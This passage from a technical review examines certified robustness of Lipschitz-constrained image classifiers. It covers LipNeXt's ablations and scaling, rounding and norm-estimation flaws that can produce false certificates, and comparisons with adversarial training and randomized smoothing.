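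The theorem as stated is false because it doesn't limit kernel size. If the kernel is as wide as the image, a shifted copy of it wraps around and overlaps it at the other end too. On a row of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves length. The published proof shows that the entries must sum to 1 or −1 and their squares to 1, but this kernel meets both conditions. The gap doesn't affect LipNeXt, because its shifts preserve length in any case.

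The theorem also doesn't apply to convolutions that mix channels, such as BCOP's. LipNeXt regains some of their freedom by multiplying each vector by an orthogonal matrix R before the shift and by Rᵀ after it. Together, these steps leave one part of the vector in place and move other parts, perpendicular to it and to one another, to neighbouring positions. BCOP's two-pixel kernels do the same with two parts. The whole block computes

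Z = σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X is now the feature map, S is the shift, M is a second orthogonal matrix, b is a list of learned constants and σ is the activation. The learned values p, one for each position, tell the network where in the image it is. Adding them doesn't change the distance between two inputs.

### The activation and the ablations

The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a share β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5 and a rotation before and after, it can reproduce MinMax, which sorts pairs of values. For the pair (−3, 4), the first rotation gives the difference and the sum, −7 and 1, each divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the difference and rotating back gives the sorted pair, (4, −3). LipNeXt uses β = 0.75, which makes the activation somewhat more nonlinear than MinMax.

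At the end of the network, a pooling step treats each channel's values over all positions as a vector and computes its length, and a final layer turns these lengths into class scores. LipNeXt therefore does not use the large dense layers that had helped CHORD LiResNet.

Hu and colleagues tested most of these choices on CIFAR-10, with a network of 256 million parameters and no generated images:

| Change | Clean | 36/255 |
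|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| No correction after each pass | 84.8 | 72.3 |
| No Lookahead | 84.4 | 72.4 |
| No shifts | 62.2 | 53.6 |
| Shifts for all channels | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| No position values | 84.3 | 72.1 |
| Zeros at the edges, with position values | 84.6 | 72.6 |
| Zeros at the edges, without position values | 84.5 | 72.4 |
| MinMax activation | 84.4 | 72.7 |
| Absolute value of half the channels | 84.6 | 72.9 |
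| Absolute value of all channels | 84.3 | 72.5 |

The shifts matter most. Without them, positions can interact only in the first layer and the final pooling, and certified accuracy falls by almost 20 points. Shifting every channel also lowers accuracy, perhaps because no channel then preserves the original position of its information.

Padding the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around helps slightly if the network has no position values and hurts slightly if it has them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the zeros had helped only by indicating position.

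Apart from the changes to the shifts, no change lowers certified accuracy by more than 1.1 points, and several of the differences are close to the sampling error. The same changes all lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-100 too, so the original design choices probably do help slightly. None of these benefits is large enough to explain LipNeXt's records. At 64 million parameters, LipNeXt is only 0.6 points ahead of BRONet on CIFAR-10, and its main advantage is that it can be scaled up.

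### One and two billion parameters

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt networks with 32 blocks and either 4,096 or 5,792 channels. Each block has two square matrices, so the networks have about one billion and two billion parameters, respectively. The smaller network certifies 40.3% of the validation images at radius 36/255 and 21.1% at radius 1. The larger network certifies 41.2% and 22.4% at the same radii.

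These networks train surprisingly fast. On a machine with eight H100 processors, the smaller LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per pass over ImageNet, while BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters, takes 10.5. LipNeXt needs only matrix multiplications and shifts and trains reliably with 16-bit numbers, although low precision raises separate questions about the certificates. LiResNet occasionally produced numbers too large for that format, so Hu and colleagues trained it with 32-bit numbers. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, for which the usual software has no efficient low-precision format.

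The largest improvement that Hu and colleagues report on ImageNet is at radius 1, from LiResNet's 14.2% to 22.4% for the larger LipNeXt. But the LiResNet figure dates from early 2023, and the papers on CHORD LiResNet and BRONet give no ImageNet result at this radius, so the gain includes any improvement those networks would have shown. The larger LipNeXt certifies a smaller share of its correct predictions at radius 1 than LiResNet did (55% against 76%), but it makes many more correct predictions.

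It is unclear how much of LipNeXt's lead on ImageNet comes from its design and how much from its size, because Hu and colleagues didn't train a small version on all 1,000 classes. Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, allows a fairer comparison. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reaches 32.0% certified accuracy there at 36/255, three percentage points more than a BRONet with 75 million. The design itself therefore seems to help when there are many classes.

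### Are the gains levelling off?

To study the effect of size more cheaply, Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certified at radius 1. They first varied the width with 32 blocks. Each row of the table has about twice as many parameters as the one before:

| Channels | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
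| 1,456 | 128 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 256 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 512 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | about 1,000 | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Each doubling added 1.6 to 2.0 points of certified accuracy, and the last added as much as the earlier ones. By contrast, LiResNet's certified accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet peaked at 24 blocks and was slightly lower at 36.

The results for depth are less clear. Hu and colleagues varied the number of blocks, first keeping the width at 2,048 channels and then keeping the total at one billion parameters. The table gives certified accuracy at radius 1, with clean accuracy in brackets.

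| Blocks | 2,048 channels | One billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22.4 (30.7) | 28.6 (49.5) |
| 16 | 24.7 (43.5) | 29.2 (50.4) |
| 32 | 26.2 (45.8) | 30.0 (51.7) |
| 64 | 26.9 (47.0) | 29.6 (51.2) |
| 128 | 26.8 (47.5) | 28.9 (50.1) |

The two entries in the last row differ by 2.1 points of certified accuracy, although they describe the same network, with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels. If the lower figure is right, extra depth stops helping after 64 blocks, but if the higher one is right, going from 64 to 128 blocks added two points, as much as doubling the parameters through width. The clean accuracy of 30.7% for eight blocks also looks wrong, since it is almost 13 points below the next entry while certified accuracy differs by only 2.3. Hu and colleagues conclude that 32 blocks are best for a billion parameters, but the lead over the other depths is at most 1.4 points, less than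 the unexplained difference between the two entries for the 128-block network.

The only doubling available to judge by on all 1,000 classes, from one to two billion parameters, added 0.9 points at radius 36/255 and 1.3 at radius 1. Every doubling of width on 400 classes added more, but the tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the gains are shrinking. The number of classes still matters a great deal at this size. The billion-parameter design certifies 30.0% of the images with 400 classes and 21.1% with 1,000.

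A comparison with BRONet gives a similar rate. The larger LipNeXt certifies 3.6 points more at 36/255 than BRONet trained on real images, and has about 25 times as many parameters. That is 0.8 points per doubling of parameters, including any benefit from the new design. The gains continue, but each doubling adds little. At 0.9 points per doubling, certifying half of the validation images would take about ten more doublings, or roughly two trillion parameters.

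Adding training data looks more efficient than adding parameters. Two million generated images improved BRONet by 3.1 points with no extra parameters. LipNeXt would need more than three further doublings in size to gain as much, if it kept improving at the same rate. Hu and colleagues suggest training LipNeXt on large collections of captioned images next.

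## Do the reported certificates hold in practice?

The certificates are proved for exact real numbers, but the reported accuracies come from programs that estimate norms, cut series short and round results. Researchers have measured only small errors in normally trained networks. On a CIFAR-10 network without convolutions, a safe norm calculation gave a certified accuracy 0.22 points lower than the usual estimate, and a search for false certificates at the standard radius found none. But researchers have also built networks that receive thousands of false certificates, and their checks don't cover the record-setting networks.

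### Estimating a layer's norm

If a program underestimates a network's Lipschitz constant by 1%, it overstates every certified radius by about 1%. The power method, which GloRo, LiResNet and CHORD LiResNet use for their norm penalties, errs by underestimating. It measures how much a layer stretches one vector, and that can't exceed the layer's largest singular value. The estimate therefore approaches the true norm from below, and stopping early makes the radius too large. The method can also miss the largest singular value if its random starting vector is perpendicular to the direction of greatest stretch.

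*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) instead uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. Each round replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares all the singular values. After n rounds, the program computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the largest singular value. It then takes the square root n times to undo the squaring. The largest singular value dominates more with each round, so the overestimate shrinks quickly.

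For a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, the true norm is 2. With (1, 1) as the starting vector for the power method, the two methods give:

| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Gram iteration takes more computation than the power method because it multiplies whole matrices. This matters less after training, when a program has to compute the norms only once. For the same reason, the power method can run for many more rounds after training than during it.

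Underestimating the norm does more harm in CPL, which divides by the square of the estimate. If the estimate is 1% too low, the layer's Lipschitz constant can reach 1.04 instead of 1. BRONet is also affected, because its earliest convolutions still rely on a norm penalty.

### Layers that are only nearly orthogonal

Cayley, BRO and Cholesky layers use closed formulas, so only rounding can make them inexact. SOC, BCOP and LOT stop an infinite process after a fixed number of steps. Stopping early can invalidate a certificate if the resulting layer stretches vectors, but not if it only shrinks them.

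Lai and colleagues cite earlier work warning that SOC's truncated series can break the Lipschitz bound. After k terms, the error is at most θᵏ/k!, where θ is the norm of the convolution inside the exponential. With the twelve terms that SOC uses after training, this bound is about two parts in a billion for θ = 1, but 0.1% for θ = 3 and 51% for θ = 5. SOC limits θ during training using an upper bound on the norm, so the truncation should be harmless as long as that limit is low.

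Lai and colleagues found a different problem with LOT. Its Newton steps can end at a matrix that isn't orthogonal if the starting weights are ill-conditioned, meaning their singular values differ greatly. This happened even with 64-bit numbers when the weights started as ordinary random values instead of the identity matrix. Running 50 steps, five times the recommended number, didn't fix it.

The reported measurement is the ratio of a layer's largest singular value to its smallest, which should be 1. A higher ratio proves that the layer isn't orthogonal, but a certificate fails only if the largest singular value exceeds 1. In exact arithmetic, LOT's steps change each singular value in the same way as Björck's iteration in BCOP, so a singular value that starts between 0 and 1 never rises above 1. Stopping the iteration early then gives a layer that shrinks some vectors, which reduces accuracy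 but leaves the certificate valid. Rounding errors could still push a singular value above 1, and the ratio alone isn't enough to rule that out.

Padding also leaves the certificates valid, for a similar reason. BRO layers add zeros around the image before the Fourier transform and, except on ImageNet, crop the extra border afterwards, which can shorten a vector but not lengthen it.

### Three flaws in the GloRo code

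Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. They proved that the program certifies an output only if that output is robust when the network is computed in exact arithmetic. While doing so, they found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues had released for GloRo.

The most serious flaw is in the power method. After each round, the code divides the vector by its length to keep the numbers in range. To avoid dividing by zero, it first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. For a layer with a norm near 1, this changes the result by about one part in a billion. But for a layer with a norm of 10⁻⁵, the length before division is 10⁻¹⁰, so the added constant is ten times the length itself. The vector then shrinks with every round, and the estimate comes out too low.

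To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained a network on MNIST without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. The two changes cancel, so the network's true Lipschitz constant stays essentially the same, but the code's estimate eventually collapses. At a radius of 1.58, the code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified test images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 13.2% (1,318 of the 10,000 test images).

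The second flaw is in how the code handles ties. When it computes the score of GloRo's extra class for uncertified images, it leaves out the predicted class by removing every class whose score equals the highest one. If all the scores are equal, no rival class remains and the code certifies the image at any radius, although the image lies exactly on the boundary between classes. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knows the weights can find such inputs for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

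The third flaw comes from rounding. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, close to the smallest normal 32-bit floating-point number, the code computes a Lipschitz constant of zero and certifies every input as robust.

All three flaws arise only with unusual weights or inputs, so they matter more for someone who downloads a network from an untrusted source than for published benchmark results. On three normally trained networks, Tobler and colleagues' certified accuracy was lower than the GloRo code's by 0.01 percentage points on MNIST, 0.03 on Fashion MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. These differences include any remaining overestimate from Gram iteration. The CIFAR-10 network had only dense layers and a certified accuracy of just 35.95%, and computing its norms in exact arithmetic took 19 hours.

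### Rounding in the network itself

Tobler and colleagues' proof still assumes that the network computes its scores exactly. Real networks round after almost every operation, which can make the scores for two inputs differ by a small fixed amount, however close the inputs are. A network that rounds is therefore not a Lipschitz function, and using a larger Lipschitz constant cannot make the certificate valid.

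The looseness of Lipschitz bounds doesn't always absorb such small errors, as Murray (2026) showed in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Using the same three networks and the same verified certifier, he crossed the class boundary with an attack and then searched back towards the original image. For each network, he collected 30 certified inputs that had a differently classified input inside the certified radius. These radii were tiny with 32-bit numbers, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, but rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009 with 16-bit numbers.

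Murray then attacked the certified test images at the standard radii (0.141 for CIFAR-10). He allowed only changes that an ordinary image file can store, and found no false certificates. At these radii, most certified images have margins well above the minimum needed for certification, and the networks' rounding errors are far smaller than the excess.

An adversary who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constant stays the same because adding a constant doesn't change any slope. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large values cause large rounding errors, which remain after the subtraction. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but Murray refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates at a radius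 of 0.3. The same change let Murray refute 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of that network's certificates). The true counts may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. It certifies an image if, for every rival class,

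M − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here M is the computed lead over that rival, and L bounds how fast the exact lead can change. E₁ bounds the rounding error at the original image, and E₂ bounds it at every other image in the ball. The proof requires both because it converts computed scores to exact ones at the original image, applies the Lipschitz bound, and then converts back to computed scores at the other image.

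The certifier finds these allowances layer by layer. It multiplies the error so far by the next layer's norm and adds the new rounding error, which grows with the length of the layer's input. It also checks that no number can become too large for the format. Murray computes the norms by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proven bound on the rounding error. This cut the calculation for the CIFAR-10 network to under 20 seconds, with a nearly identical result.

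The table gives certified accuracy for four of his networks, run with 32-bit numbers. EMNIST is a larger set of handwritten characters. The last column uses a 64-bit run of the same network to replace some worst-case estimates with measurements.

| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
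| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The CIFAR-10 network lost more than half of its certified accuracy, while an EMNIST network with the same hidden layers lost less than one percentage point. Murray attributes the difference to the length of the inputs relative to the radius, because rounding errors grow with input length. The input length is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for EMNIST.

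The loss comes from worst-case bounds that assume rounding errors add up in the most harmful way, so it doesn't mean that half of the CIFAR-10 certificates were false. The direct search had found no false certificate at this radius. With 64-bit numbers, the allowance for rounding is so small that no certificates are lost. Running the network at that precision would solve the problem for networks of this size, though it takes more computation. With 16-bit numbers, the method can't certify any images.

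### The record-setting networks

Overstating the certified radii by a few percent could change the order of close competitors, but it can't explain the 23-point rise in certified accuracy since 2019. The certified accuracy of the largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt falls by 13 points between radii of 36/255 and 72/255, so overstating its radii by 1% would add only about 0.1 points at 36/255. If BRONet's radii were overstated by about 2%, correcting them would erase its 0.2-point lead over CHORD LiResNet.

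Programming errors, such as the one in the public SLL code, can have larger effects. Others have confirmed the published figures for CHORD LiResNet by rerunning its released code, but a rerun would repeat any such error.

Attacks provide a partial check on the certificates. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a mid-sized BRONet and measured 76.1% accuracy under attack at 36/255, which is above the certified 69.9%, as it should be if the certificates are valid. But this comparison would reveal an error only if it had inflated certified accuracy by more than six points. Murray used a stricter test, attacking the certified images one by one, because a single successful attack disproves a certificate.

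The largest open question is LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. They don't report the precision they used for certification or how far the final matrices are from orthogonal. The correction after each pass over the data should leave little error from the shortened exponentials at the end of training, but rounding the finished weights could introduce more.

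Rounding the entries of a large orthogonal matrix to bfloat16 typically raises its largest singular value to about 1.002. LipNeXt's 32 blocks each apply at least two such matrices, so the product of their norms would be about 1.15 instead of 1. If the certified network used bfloat16 weights, a strict bound would shrink the certified radii by about 13%, and the largest CIFAR-10 network would lose roughly two points of certified accuracy. The network's actual slope would probably increase much less, because the matrices' directions of greatest stretch rarely line up. With 32-bit weights, the product would exceed 1 by only about two parts in a million.

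Murray's method can't yet determine whether the reported certificates hold in practice. His certifier handles dense ReLU networks. He expects the theory to extend to convolutions, but expects residual connections to need further work. The certifier also doesn't model how graphics processors combine 16-bit multiplication with 32-bit addition, which makes their errors much smaller than the worst case for pure 16-bit arithmetic. ImageNet would be harder than CIFAR-10. If its pixel values are about as large as CIFAR-10's, the norm of a 224×224 image is about 1,450 times the usual radius. That is seven times the ratio on CIFAR-10, which was already a problem.

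## How far does certified accuracy fall below accuracy under attack, and why?

For CHORD LiResNet, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 4.2 points below accuracy under attack at radius 36/255, and 16.1 points below at 108/255. At radius 0.5, adversarially trained networks, which come without proofs, keep about 85% accuracy under attack, while a Lipschitz network tuned for that radius certifies 52.2%. Roughly half of this gap arises because the certified radius is smaller than the true distance to the class boundary, and the rest because the Lipschitz networks are less robust. Known theorems do not rule out a much better Lipschitz classifier, but the difficulty seems to be training one that also works on new images.

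### One network, certified and attacked

Hu et al. and Lai et al. tested their own networks with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Each cell of the table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, followed by accuracy under attack.

| Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL XL | 78.5 | 64.4 / 71.3 | – | – |
| SLL X-Large | 73.3 | 64.8 or 65.8 / 70.3 | 55.7 or 58.4 / 65.4 | 47.1 or 51.3 / 60.2 |
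| BRONet, 37 million parameters | 81.1 | 69.9 / 76.1 | 55.3 / 69.7 | 40.4 / 62.6 |
| CHORD LiResNet | 87.0 | 78.1 / 82.3 | 66.6 / 76.4 | 53.5 / 69.6 |

The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so even a perfect certificate could add at most 4.2 points to CHORD LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255. At 108/255 it could add up to 16.1 points, more than twice the increase in the record at that radius since 2022.

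At a radius of 36/255, CHORD LiResNet's certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy of CPL XL and SLL under attack. Better certificates for the older networks could not have closed that gap, because certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack. The largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy, 81.7%, is almost as high as CHORD LiResNet's accuracy under attack.

The gap widens with the radius, perhaps because certified radii fall short of the attack radii by a roughly constant factor. CHORD LiResNet's accuracy under attack is 76.4% at a radius of 72/255 and 69.6% at 108/255. By interpolation, its certified accuracy falls to the same levels at about 41/255 and 63/255, both a little under 60% of the attack radius. For BRONet the share is about half. With a constant factor, the shortfall would grow in proportion to the radius, and so would the number of images it affects.

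Brau and colleagues explain the shortfall geometrically. Suppose a two-class classifier uses a single score F that is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero on the boundary. If F is 1-Lipschitz, its absolute value at an image can't exceed the image's distance to the boundary, so that value can serve as the certified radius. The radius equals the distance only if F changes at the maximum permitted rate all the way to the boundary. If F changes at half that rate on average, the certificate covers half the distance.

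A signed distance classifier has a score equal to the distance to the boundary, so its certificate at each image is exactly the length of the smallest change that alters the prediction. Near the boundary, a smooth score has this property if its slope is 1 throughout the surrounding region. Orthogonal layers help keep the slope at 1, but the final score also depends on directions that later layers discard.

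For the 2021 network of Leino and colleagues, certified accuracy was 10.8 points below accuracy under attack. Judging by the steepest slope that a search could find, about half of this gap came from overestimating the network's Lipschitz constant. The rest came from applying the network's steepest slope to every image, even where the network is less steep, and from any successful attacks that were missed.

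### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training alters each training image to raise the network's loss, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. In symbols, it looks for weights θ that minimize the average over training images x of

max over allowed δ of loss(θ, x + δ).

The attack only approximates this maximum, so training minimizes an underestimate of the worst loss and doesn't guarantee robustness. A common recipe uses ten attack steps per image, which makes each training step take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*).

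RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares such networks using a set of attacks called AutoAttack. Developers might tune a defence to those attacks, so the site also accepts results from attacks designed for a single network. Its Euclidean test on CIFAR-10 uses a radius of 0.5, about 3.5 times the usual certification radius.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, reached about 85% accuracy under attack at radius 0.5, with a clean accuracy of about 95%. The best accuracy under attack today is at least that high. The CHORD LiResNet that Hu and colleagues tuned for this radius certifies 52.2%, about 33 points below the 85%. LipNeXt probably doesn't change the gap much without retuning. Its 512-million-parameter network would certify about 49% at radius 0.5 if its certified accuracy kept falling at the rate it does between 72/255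 and 108/255.

Even a perfect certificate would leave at least 11 points of the 33-point gap. The tuned CHORD LiResNet has a clean accuracy of 74.3%, and no network can be robustly correct on an image that it mislabels without an attack.

For the version with 87.0% clean accuracy, extending the results to radius 0.5 suggests a certified accuracy of about 46% and an accuracy under attack of about 65%. A better certificate could recover at most the gap between these two figures. The remaining gap, from 65% to 85%, reflects a real difference between the networks, as far as AutoAttack can measure it.

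The gap is much smaller at a radius of 36/255. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack there must lie between its 85% at the larger radius and its 95% on clean images, since a smaller radius gives the attacker fewer options. LipNeXt's certified accuracy of 81.7% is between 3 and 13 points lower. The gap at this radius therefore depends heavily on clean accuracy.

At small radii, adversarially trained networks are clearly more accurate on clean images than Lipschitz networks. Among the settings compared in *VanillaBench* (2026), they lose the least clean accuracy relative to ordinary networks in the Euclidean test at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Lipschitz networks lose more, even when they are trained for smaller perturbations. CHORD LiResNet mislabels 13% of the unaltered test images, and the largest LipNeXt mislabels 7.3%.

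### Why the 74% record is a different test

The best-known figure in this field is an accuracy under attack of 73.71% on CIFAR-10, which Bartoldson and colleagues achieved with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It looks lower than LipNeXt's certified 81.7%, but the attacker in that test has far more freedom. Each of the 3,072 values may change by up to 8/255, so the Euclidean length of the whole change can reach

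(8/255) · √3072 ≈ 1.74,

more than 12 times the usual certification radius.

But a Euclidean change of 36/255 can be made entirely to one colour value, which the other test does not allow, so accuracy in one test does not directly bound accuracy in the other.

Lai and colleagues ran this attack on a BRONet with a clean accuracy of 81.6%. Its accuracy fell to 68.8% when every input value could change by up to 2/255, and to 21.0% at 8/255. The results show how much harder this test is than the usual Euclidean one, but they don't count against BRONet's design, because the network was not trained for this threat.

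SortNet allows a fairer comparison because it is designed for ℓ∞ perturbations. Altstidl and colleagues used it to reach a certified accuracy of 41.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, 32 points below the accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues measured under attack. The gap is almost the same in the Euclidean case at radius 0.5.

A network with a tight certificate can also be a poor classifier. Lai and colleagues cite a network trained with interval bound propagation, which certifies by tracking the range of values each layer can produce. At 8/255, its certified accuracy is 35.3% and its accuracy under attack is 35.4%, so a better certificate could add at most 0.1 percentage points. But its clean accuracy is only 48.9%, because the training that tightened the certificate also made the network worse at telling the classes apart.

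### Compared with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also certifies more CIFAR-10 images than Lipschitz networks do. The table compares CHORD LiResNet with the 2019 method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter and with the best smoothing results that Hu and colleagues list. Clean accuracies are in brackets. Entries in the same column can come from different networks.

| Radius | Smoothing, 2019 | Best smoothing listed | CHORD LiResNet |
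|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.0 (75.0) | 79.3 (91.2) | 69.5 (87.0) |
| 0.5 | 43.0 (75.0) | 65.5 (91.2) | 52.2 (74.3) |
| 0.75 | 32.0 (65.0) | 51.9 (80.1) | 41.7 (70.0) |
| 1 | 22.0 (66.0) | 39.8 (56.1) | 35.1 (68.1) |

CHORD LiResNet beats the 2019 method at every radius but trails the best later methods by 5 to 13 points. LipNeXt has narrowed the gap somewhat. Interpolating between the results for its largest network at radii 36/255 and 72/255 gives an estimated certified accuracy of about 72% at radius 0.25. The same interpolation for CHORD LiResNet gives 69.2%, close to the reported 69.5%.

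The two top smoothing entries, at radii 0.25 and 0.5, come from a 2022 method by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues. The method adds random noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. The classifier can be any network, including a large transformer.

The certificate comes from the strength of the vote. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and p_B the same probability for the runner-up. The certified radius is

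(σ/2) · [Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, Ψ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 0.58.

These probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them by sampling. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is above about 0.99993, for which Ψ⁻¹ is 3.8. The certified radius then can't exceed 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Certifying a radius of 1 with this many samples requires a larger σ, and the added noise obscures the image and tends to lower clean accuracy.

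Smoothing also gives a weaker guarantee, because its certificates can be false, usually with a probability of at most 0.1%. Across 10,000 test images, that is at most about ten false certificates on average, too few to explain a ten-point lead. The errors matter more in security applications, where an attacker may look for inputs with false certificates. Hu and colleagues consider the risk unacceptable there and point out that lowering the error rate takes many more samples.

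Most smoothing papers test on at most 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of 1.3 to 1.6 points at these accuracies. Small differences between smoothing methods are therefore uncertain, but smoothing's lead over CHORD LiResNet at radii up to 0.75 is too large to be noise.

Randomized smoothing's lead over Lipschitz classifiers is even larger on ImageNet. At radius 1, Cohen and colleagues reached 37% certified accuracy in 2019 and Carlini and colleagues reached about 54% in 2022, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 22.4%. Carlini and colleagues' method benefits from a strong pretrained classifier, whereas LipNeXt has to learn everything from ImageNet under its Lipschitz bound.

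### Smoothing is a Lipschitz method too

Brau and colleagues show that smoothing depends on a global Lipschitz constant, so it does not avoid the limits of one. Averaging over Gaussian noise makes any classifier's output vary gradually. If f̂ is the smoothed probability of a class, the function Ψ⁻¹(f̂(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original network. The difference between two such scores has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the margin by 2/σ gives the radius formula above.

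So some functions with a known global Lipschitz constant already have margins large enough to certify about 79% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.25, up to the small statistical uncertainty. This is strong evidence that a global constant can certify more images than current Lipschitz networks do.

The smoothed function has no simple formula. Evaluating it exactly would require averaging over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, and approximating it takes thousands of runs of a network. A Lipschitz network has to produce a comparable function in a single run. Such functions exist, so the remaining question is whether a network of practical size can compute them and whether training can find them.

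### What Lipschitz networks can represent

CIFAR-10 images are far apart compared with the radii that papers certify. At a radius of 36/255, certified images of different classes must be more than 0.28 apart. Prach and Lampert's measurements imply that the nearest training image to a typical CIFAR-10 image is about 8 away, so the nearest one with a different label is at least that far. Leino (2023) makes the same point about common benchmarks in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*.

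Such separation is enough for a perfect Lipschitz classifier on any finite set of images. For each class i, let

fᵢ(x) = −(distance from x to the nearest image of class i).

Let fᵢ(x) be minus the distance from x to the nearest image of class i. Moving x by some length changes this distance by at most that length, so fᵢ is 1-Lipschitz. At an image of class i, fᵢ is zero. If images of different classes are more than 2r apart, every other score at that image is below −2r, so the margin exceeds 2r. The difference between two scores changes by at most twice the length x moves, so the certified radius exceeds r.

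The 2025 approximation proof for 1-Lipschitz residual networks, by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, covers only functions with one output. This limit does not rule out certification in principle, because the construction above needs only one output at a time, so ten separate networks could compute the ten scores.

Anil and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for networks that sort their values. Their proof uses the fact that a family of functions can approximate every function that obeys the Lipschitz bound if it meets two conditions. The maximum and minimum of any two members must also be members, and for any two inputs and any pair of output values the bound allows, some member must take those values at those inputs. Sorting lets the networks compute the maxima and minima. But the proof is for distance measured by the largest change to any single value, and Brau and colleagues caution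 that it doesn't extend directly to Euclidean distance.

These theorems rule out an absolute barrier, but they concern what some network of unlimited size could do. They don't establish how accurate a trained network will be. The functions fᵢ store every image in the set, including the test images, whereas a real classifier has to be built without the test images or their labels. Storing only the training images would make the construction a nearest-neighbour classifier, which needs an enormous number of images to work well.

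### The cost of flat pieces

Leino's 2023 paper gives a reason a tight certificate might require a very large network. Networks with ReLU or MinMax activations are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of images into regions and compute a linear function in each. But the distance to a boundary is usually curved.

A certificate can fall short of the true distance to the boundary even when the function's slope is 1 almost everywhere. Suppose one class occupies the part of the plane where x and y are both negative. The function max(x, y), which MinMax computes, is zero on the boundary of this region and has slope 1 almost everywhere. At the point (1, 1) it equals 1, but the distance to the boundary is √2, so the certificate covers 71% of the distance. Adding a third linear piece, (x + y)/√2, makes the certificate exact at that point and raises the worst case in the plane to 92%.

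The shortfall grows with dimension. In d dimensions, the same function equals 1 at the point (1, 1, …, 1), while the distance to the corner is √d. Approximating the true distance closely in every direction takes a great many linear pieces, so the network must be larger than placing the boundary correctly requires.

Leino suggests smooth activations as a remedy. LipNeXt already has one curved step, because its final pooling computes the Euclidean length of each channel's values. Its other activations are piecewise linear, and its published ablations don't test whether the curved step makes certificates tighter. The example above is a worst case. An attack on CHORD LiResNet suggests a shortfall of about 40%, but that measurement doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from flat pieces rather than other causes.

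### Capacity

Hu and colleagues name limited capacity as the main problem of Lipschitz classifiers. They cite *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), in which Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting noisy data smoothly takes many parameters. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples, each with d values, more closely than the noise in their labels would justify. Under suitable assumptions about the data, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

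√(n·d/p),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An ordinary network needs only about n parameters to fit the examples, but one with a Lipschitz constant near 1 needs about n·d.

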